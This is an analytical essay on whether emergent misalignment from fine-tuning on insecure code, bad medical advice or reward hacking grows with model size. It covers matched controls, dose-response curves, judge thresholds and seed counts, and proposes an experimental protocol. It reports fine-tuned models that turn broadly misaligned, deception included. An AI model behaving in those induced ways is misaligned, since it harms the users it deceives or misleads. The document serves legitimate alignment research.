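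This benchmark mostly tests openly harmful inducers. Where a dataset came in several versions, the researchers chose the most overt one. Insecure code was among the weakest inducers, with a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, averaged over the eight models. Because insecure-code training produced almost no misalignment on those questions at any size, the benchmark doesn't contradict the evidence that size matters for insecure code.

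In other results, the effect of size depends on the model family. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Turner and colleagues saw misalignment rise with size in Qwen and Llama but not in Gemma, and Minegishi and colleagues found that it fell with size in Gemma 2. Drake and Eberstadt also trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code. The model learned the task, since about 21% of its code was insecure, compared with 10% for the control. But only 1.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control. Gemma-2-27B is nearly as large as Qwen2.5-32B, so parameter count is unlikely to explain why it showed so little misalignment.

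Dickson and colleagues tested models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the larger ones tended to be less misaligned, with a correlation of 0.63 in that direction. This is weak evidence that misalignment falls with size, because the p-value was 0.07 and all the rates were low. The result is consistent with the nine smaller models in Schreiber and Goldstein's own data, which show no clear increase in misalignment below 200 billion parameters.

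### The recipes side by side

The next table collects the comparisons. The entries for Chua, Taylor, Turner and Dickson and their colleagues are based on other researchers' summaries, and a dash marks a setting that those summaries omit. The number of seeds for OpenAI's models is also a dash because the supplement's summary of the comparison doesn't give it.

| Experiment | Sizes | Inducer | Learning rate | Rank | Steps | Seeds | Result |
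|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, sizes secret | Insecure code | Set by OpenAI, with a multiplier | Secret | 1,500 for GPT-4o | – | More in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1-mini, almost none in GPT-4o-mini |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 4B to 671B, plus GPT-4o | Insecure code | Chosen per model by a rule | 32 | 43 | 2 for most | Correlation 0.67 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 4B to 671B | Medical advice | Not specified separately | 32 | At least 40 | 1 result per model | Correlation 0.90 |
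| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 32B | Insecure code | Same for all, 0.00001 | 1 to 64 | 750 | 1 | About 2% or less at 7B and 14B, up to 10.4% at 32B |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5 7B, 32B | Medical advice | 0.00002 at 32B | Full fine-tuning | One epoch at 32B | 3 | 24.2% at 7B, 19.2% at 32B |
| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | 4B to 70B | 13 datasets | Same for all, 0.00001 | 32 | One epoch | 1 | No clear trend |
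| Chua and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, 32B | Medical advice | – | – | – | – | 0% to 9% at 8B, about 42% at 32B |
| Taylor and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, 32B | Reward hacking | – | – | – | – | More at 32B, but weak or absent in both |
| Turner and colleagues | 0.5B to 32B | Harmful advice | – | LoRA at larger sizes | – | – | Rises in Qwen and Llama, not in Gemma |
| Dickson and colleagues | 1B to 32B | – | – | – | – | – | Weak reverse trend |

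None of these experiments tried a range of learning rates at every size, so each tests a model at only one point on its dose-response curve, or four in the rank ladder. The low misalignment rates in Drake and Eberstadt's smaller models on insecure code, in the mini models and in most of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models could therefore reflect a poorly matched dose rather than low susceptibility.

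A high misalignment rate in a small model is easier to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B gave broadly misaligned answers about a quarter of the time, while a model trained on good advice would be expected to stay near zero, as the 32-billion-parameter model did when trained that way. The 7-billion model's result holds however the larger model is trained. The training recipe could still hide a difference in susceptibility between the two sizes, because a different learning rate might have raised the 32-billion model's rate well above the 7-billion model's.

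Model width can't explain every difference. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have widths of 4,096 and 5,120, so the rule for standard LoRA would lower the larger model's learning rate by only about 11%. A correction that small is unlikely to turn 42% into less than 9%, unless the result is extremely sensitive to the learning rate. Differences in depth, or in how quickly the two models learn the data, could still matter.

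Chua and colleagues found a large gap between those two models, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found almost none. Both compared the same pair, so size alone can't explain why their results differ. The inducers, training settings and evaluation questions may all have contributed. Reasoning may have too, because Chua and colleagues studied models that reason before answering, whereas the benchmark switched reasoning off. If reasoning makes the larger model's misalignment easier to see or more severe, a sweep across model sizes could find a size effect with reasoning on and miss it with reasoning off.

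The usual cut-off for misaligned answers, an alignment score of 30, can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose that training lowers a small model's typical score from 90 to 40 and a large model's from 90 to 25. Both scores fall a lot, but only the large model now has most of its answers counted as misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt raise this problem about their own comparison of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It is less of a concern for Schreiber and Goldstein, who used average scores and found that using a threshold led to the same conclusion in all 23 runs.

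Afonin and colleagues put harmful examples in the model's prompt instead of training on them, so there was no learning rate, rank or number of steps to match. According to Drake and Eberstadt, larger models were typically more susceptible. This could partly be because larger models also tend to be better at picking up patterns from a prompt in general. The results also depended on the inducer. Schreiber and Goldstein report misalignment rates of 2% to 17% with medical and security examples, and zero with insecure code.

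## What should a fair comparison across sizes hold equal?

Drake and Eberstadt trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on insecure code at one learning rate, while Schreiber and Goldstein chose a separate rate for each model. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting comparisons measure different things. A researcher could also adjust the training until all the models have learned the harmful task equally well, or until they all misbehave equally often.

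| Held equal | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | What does this recipe do to each model? | The recipe may suit one size better than another |
| Quality of tuning | How misaligned does each model become when someone trains it well? | The answer depends on what "well" means |
| Learning of the harmful task | How far does misbehaviour spread from a given amount of learning? | Ignores any effect of size on the learning itself |
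| Rate of misbehaviour | Do equally misaligned models work the same way inside? | Can't show which model is more susceptible |

### Same settings or tuned settings

Fine-tuning every model with identical settings measures the total effect of size under one recipe, including any tendency of wider models to change more at each step. This is the right comparison for a company whose customers all fine-tune with the same defaults. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size in general, because a different learning rate might reverse the models' ranking.

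Tuning each model separately requires a goal, such as keeping the output readable. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used a default learning rate of 0.00004, but halved it for Llama and Phi-4 on insecure code because the default badly degraded their output. That goal is sensible and doesn't involve looking at the misalignment rate. But those two models received a smaller dose than the others, so readers need to know about the change.

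Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report such choices well in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code and published the settings for each.

| Model | Epochs | Learning rate | Rank | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 9B and 27B | 3 | 0.00002 | 64 | 128 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 0.00002 | 64 | 128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0.00001 | 64 | 128 |
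| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1 | 0.00001 | 32 | 64 |

The three Qwen3.5 models form a size sweep with identical settings. Gemma and Llama can't be compared this way because Gemma trained for three times as many epochs at twice the learning rate. Cao and colleagues also compared one epoch with three, but they warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of epochs because the learning rate changed too. Readers can identify these differences only because the settings were published.

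### Equal learning of the harmful task

Suppose larger models become more misaligned partly because they learn the insecure-code data more thoroughly. To match the models on loss, a researcher would stop training the large model when it reached the small model's final loss. This would remove the extra learning and the misalignment it caused. The comparison would then show only whether a large model becomes more misaligned from the same amount of learning, and could find no difference even if size matters a great deal in practice.

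Raw loss is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned about security flaws, because larger models usually predict ordinary code better before any fine-tuning. In a hypothetical example, a small model's loss might fall from 0.50 to 0.35 and a large one's from 0.38 to 0.35. Both end at the same loss, but the small model's has fallen five times as far.

A more direct measure would use the fact that the insecure and secure datasets answer the same requests. For N requests kept out of training, a researcher could calculate

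$$\text{preference} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(\text{insecure answer}_i) - \log p(\text{secure answer}_i)\right]$$

with each log probability divided by the answer's length in tokens. Anything that makes both answers more likely, such as getting used to the format, largely cancels out. The rise in this preference during training would show how far the model has moved towards the flawed code in particular.

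Testing the code a model writes is more realistic but can be uninformative. At the end of one of Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tuning runs, 10.8% of the model's code counted as insecure, compared with 9.7% for the control trained on secure code. Two models matched on that percentage might have learned very different amounts.

### Equal misbehaviour

If researchers want to know whether a small model can stand in for a large one in studies of internal mechanisms, they should compare models that are about equally misaligned. Otherwise, a difference in the models' internal values could exist only because one misbehaves more.

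Drake and Eberstadt's 7- and 32-billion-parameter models come close to such a match after training on bad medical advice. Steering both models away from the misalignment persona during that training had the same surprising effect, which is some evidence that they share a mechanism.

A matched comparison can't show which model is more susceptible, because the researcher chose the doses to make the rates equal. The doses are informative, but comparing them means comparing points on two dose-response curves.

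Models with equal overall rates can also misbehave in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the 1,317 pairs, at least one of the eight kinds of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20 on the benchmark's scale, where 1 is the largest possible increase. The largest difference was most often in deception. Researchers should therefore match models on several kinds of misbehaviour before comparing their internal mechanisms. They should also measure the chosen models again with fresh answers, because a model picked for scoring exactly 10% may have done so partly by luck.

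### Why one dose isn't enough

An invented example shows how much can depend on the dose. Suppose that the misalignment rate follows

$$\text{response} = \text{maximum} \times \frac{\text{dose}}{\text{dose} + \text{half-dose}}$$

where the half-dose is the number of harmful examples that produces half the maximum response. A small model has a maximum of 40% and a half-dose of 400. A large model has a maximum of 20% and a half-dose of 100.

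| Harmful examples | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 200 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 500 | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 19.0% |
| 6,000 | 37.5% | 19.7% |

A researcher who used 100 examples would conclude that larger models are more susceptible, and one who used 2,000 would conclude that smaller models are. Both would have measured correctly, because "susceptible" can mean either responding to less data, as the large model does, or ending up more misaligned, as the small one does.

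Comparing how many examples each model needs to reach a fixed rate doesn't avoid the problem, because which model needs fewer depends on the rate chosen. To reach 10%, the small model needs 133 examples and the large one needs 100. To reach 15%, the small model needs 240 and the large one needs 300. The large model never reaches 25%.

Something like this curve may occur in practice. *emergent misalignment evident in activations at low*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes adapters trained with different shares of bad medical advice. The author measured how far each model's activations had shifted from those of a model trained only on good advice. A 5% share of bad advice produced 28% of the shift caused by entirely bad advice, and a 10% share produced 45%. The formula above gives both numbers if the half-dose is about 16%, though two points are a weak test of a formula. The author also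 reports that behavioural tests did not detect the effect of low doses, so the curve for misbehaviour could have a much larger half-dose than the curve for internal change.

Measured curves can also fall at high doses, as they did in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code runs, but this formula's curve can only rise. A researcher should test enough doses to reveal any peak, and plot the results before fitting a curve.

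### Answers that drop out of the count

Even a full curve can mislead if the scoring treats small and large models differently. Drake and Eberstadt reproduced the original insecure-code recipe and got a misalignment rate of 4.8% or 6.6%, depending on the denominator. Their own scorer, which counts only answers in prose, gave 4.0% of all answers. The highest figure is 1.65 times the lowest for the same recipe, a gap as large as some reported effects of size.

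The choice of denominator matters most when many answers are incoherent. Cao and colleagues added a steering vector to Qwen3.5-27B at several strengths and gave it 313 harmful requests. As the strength rose from 1 to 2.5, the share of all answers that were both coherent and harmful rose from 0.3% to 37.4%. It then fell to 12.8% at strength 3 and to zero at strength 5 because most answers had become incoherent, not because the model had become safe again. At strength 3, only 63 answers were still coherent, and 40 of those (63%) were harmful. At strength 5, only four were coherent.

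Dropping the coherence requirement would make the comparison worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that a judge scoring for harm tends to give meaningless text a bad score, so the misalignment rate would rise whenever fluency fell. If small models lose fluency at lower doses than large ones, either keeping or dropping the requirement could produce an apparent effect of size. It is safest to report the number of coherent answers alongside both rates.

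Answers in code raise a similar problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) excludes them in its insecure-code experiments, and excludes recipes in an experiment where recipes were on topic. Its coherence cut-off is usually 50, but it is 99 in a variant with a template from Flask, a web-programming tool. Such exclusions are reasonable within an experiment, but the resulting rates can't be compared directly across experiments.

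*Trait-space Monitoring* also excludes refusals. Suppose a model gives 10 misaligned answers, 40 refusals and 50 harmless answers. Its misalignment rate is 10% with refusals included and 17% without them. A large model could therefore look more misaligned because it refuses more often.

Making a model write prose can show whether its code answers hide misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt asked a fully fine-tuned coding model to reason in words before answering, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, so the code answers had not been hiding much misalignment. The same check would be useful at each size in a sweep, since models may differ in how often they answer in code.

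The prompt format should also suit every model. Schreiber and Goldstein used unfinished sentences because base models can complete them without having learned to follow instructions. A sweep of instruct models could use the chat format, but also running a plain format would show whether the models' ranking depends on the format.

The judge and its thresholds add more uncertainty. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on a threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for comparisons within one model. It measured how much a later round of training reduced misalignment. Raising the alignment threshold from 20 to 40 increased the average reduction from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, but the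 direction of the change stayed the same in at least 96% of the 75 runs. The ranking of different models may be less stable, because one model's scores could cluster just above the threshold and another's just below it.

People should also read some of the answers at each size. If the judge mislabels a small model's clumsy answers more often than a large model's fluent ones, the error will look like an effect of size. In Drake and Eberstadt, one author rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels, in a sample that deliberately included many flagged answers. The author agreed with the judge on 60 of the 80 answers it had labeled misaligned.

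### What a matched control removes

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also raise a model's misalignment rate. When Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. When they trained it on crude toilet humour, 4.52% did. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found that Qwen3-4B counted as emergently misaligned after training on several ordinary, benign datasets.

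A matched control measures this background effect, provided that it shares the harmful run's seed as well as its settings. Its answers should also be about as long as the harmful ones, a precaution that changed the result for Rao and colleagues. The quantity to compare between sizes is then

$$\text{excess} = \text{rate after harmful training} - \text{rate after harmless training}$$

Cao and colleagues' results show why every size needs its own control. After insecure-code training, the three Qwen3.5 models gave coherent harmful answers to the same 313 requests at rates that rose with size:

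| Model | Before training | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 9.9% |

The largest model still shows half its rate when trained on secure code instead. If the smaller models' controls had scored 2%, their excess would be about the same as the largest model's, and the trend would disappear. If their controls had also scored 9.9%, the trend would be much steeper in the excess than in the raw rates. These requests are openly harmful, so the test measures compliance more than emergent misalignment, but the same argument applies to ordinary questions.

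A control doesn't remove every difference that existed before training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 that persisted after they allowed for size. They caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. A sweep should therefore report each model's score before any training, as well as its control's score.

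### How many answers and how many seeds

Small differences need many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each model needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers. For rates of 2% and 4%, this gives 1,140. *Trait-space Monitoring* samples one answer to each of 72 questions at every checkpoint, so a single misaligned answer moves the rate by 1.4 percentage points. That may be enough to notice a model going badly wrong during training, but it can't separate 2% from 4%.

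The calculation assumes the answers are independent, but a hundred answers to one question are not, because a model that misbehaves on that question may do so repeatedly. Asking more questions is usually better than sampling more answers to the same few.

Sampling more answers from each model doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. In Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA runs on insecure code, one of five seeds stayed at 0.12%, while the others gave 4.75%, 5.12%, 5.50% and 2.88%. Each run had 800 answers, so sampling error can't explain the gap. The induction barely changed the 0.12% model's answers, but it did move the model's internal values 6.6 units along the persona direction, compared with 2.0 for its control.

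If one run in five fails like this by chance, a sweep of three sizes with one seed each has a 49% chance of including at least one failure. One failure in five runs gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, but even half that rate would be a serious problem for the single-seed sweeps in the literature.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives a standard calculation for the number of seeds. Matching its examples, the number needed for each model is

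$$\text{seeds} = 2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The guide stresses that σ must come from separate training runs, not from the spread of answers within one. Drake and Eberstadt's five rates have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would therefore take about 4 seeds per size, and a difference of 2 points about 20. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because five runs give only a rough estimate of σ and the rates don't follow a bell curve.

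Fine-tuning results also vary across seeds in work unrelated to misalignment. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA to reason in Greek, and accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across three seeds. That variation was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change it tested.

### A protocol for one model family

A single set of runs can support all four comparisons if it covers several doses and saves checkpoints. The plan below uses the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. None is a mixture-of-experts model, and the two largest have the same width, which helps separate width from other aspects of size.

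1. Choose two inducers, insecure code and bad medical advice. Both have harmless versions with the same prompts. Medical advice also serves as a check on the set-up, since it has already misaligned a 7-billion-parameter model. If it fails to do so here, a null result on insecure code means little.

2. Put a rank-32 adapter on every linear layer of every model, with alpha 64 and rank-stabilised scaling. Start B at zero and A at random. Keep the batch size at 8, and hold the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. A checkpoint then closely resembles the end of a shorter run, which isn't true when the rate falls to zero on a schedule.

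3. Run a pilot at each size with learning rates of 0.000003, 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, using two seeds. This takes 40 runs per inducer. Choose one rate that trains all the models acceptably, and also find the rate that gives each model its lowest loss on held-out examples while at least 90% of its answers stay coherent. Make both choices without using the misalignment rates. The common rate gives the comparison with identical settings, and the separate rates give the tuned one.

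4. Build training sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of harmful answers, using each prompt once and filling the remainder with harmless answers. For insecure code, use shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. For medical advice, which seems to work at lower shares, use 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 100%. Every run then has 750 steps, and the 0% run is the matched control.

5. Save checkpoints after 12, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 750 steps. In the fully harmful runs, these correspond to between 96 and 6,000 harmful examples, so they trace a second dose-response curve, with number instead of share as the dose. This matters because harmless answers to similar requests may actively counteract the harmful ones.

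6. Train five seeds at the lowest and highest shares and two at each share in between, using new seeds rather than those from the pilot. That makes 64 runs per inducer for each way of setting the learning rate. Five seeds should reveal differences of about 4 or 5 percentage points. Add more if the models turn out to be closer than that, and keep every failed run in the results.

7. Sample 25 answers to each of 48 questions from the finished models, in the chat format and again in a plain one. This gives 1,200 answers per format. Use a smaller sample at the earlier checkpoints to find the interesting region, then sample those checkpoints fully. Test each original model in the same way before any training.

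8. Sort the answers into misaligned prose, other coherent prose, code, refusals and incoherent text, with a separate count of misaligned answers in code. Publish these counts for every seed and checkpoint, along with the raw judge scores, so that readers can apply any denominator or threshold. Have someone read at least 100 answers from each size without seeing the judge's labels.

9. Publish a table of settings with one row per model. It should include the width, depth, learning rate, schedule, steps, adapter scale and number of trained parameters, as well as the loss at the start and end. Add the preference for insecure over secure answers at each checkpoint, and the equivalent for medical advice.

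A researcher can then compare the models at equal task learning by picking the checkpoints where that preference has risen by the same amount. To compare internal mechanisms, they can pick checkpoints with similar rates of each kind of misbehaviour and sample from them again. Neither comparison needs new training.

Before starting the main runs, the researcher should write down what would count as an effect of size. One reasonable rule is that the smaller model's excess misalignment must stay below the larger model's at every dose where either is clearly above zero, at both the common and the tuned learning rates. The smaller model must also have learned to prefer the harmful answers, since otherwise the induction may have been too weak. If the two models' dose curves cross, the researcher should report the dose at which they cross, with its uncertainty across seeds.
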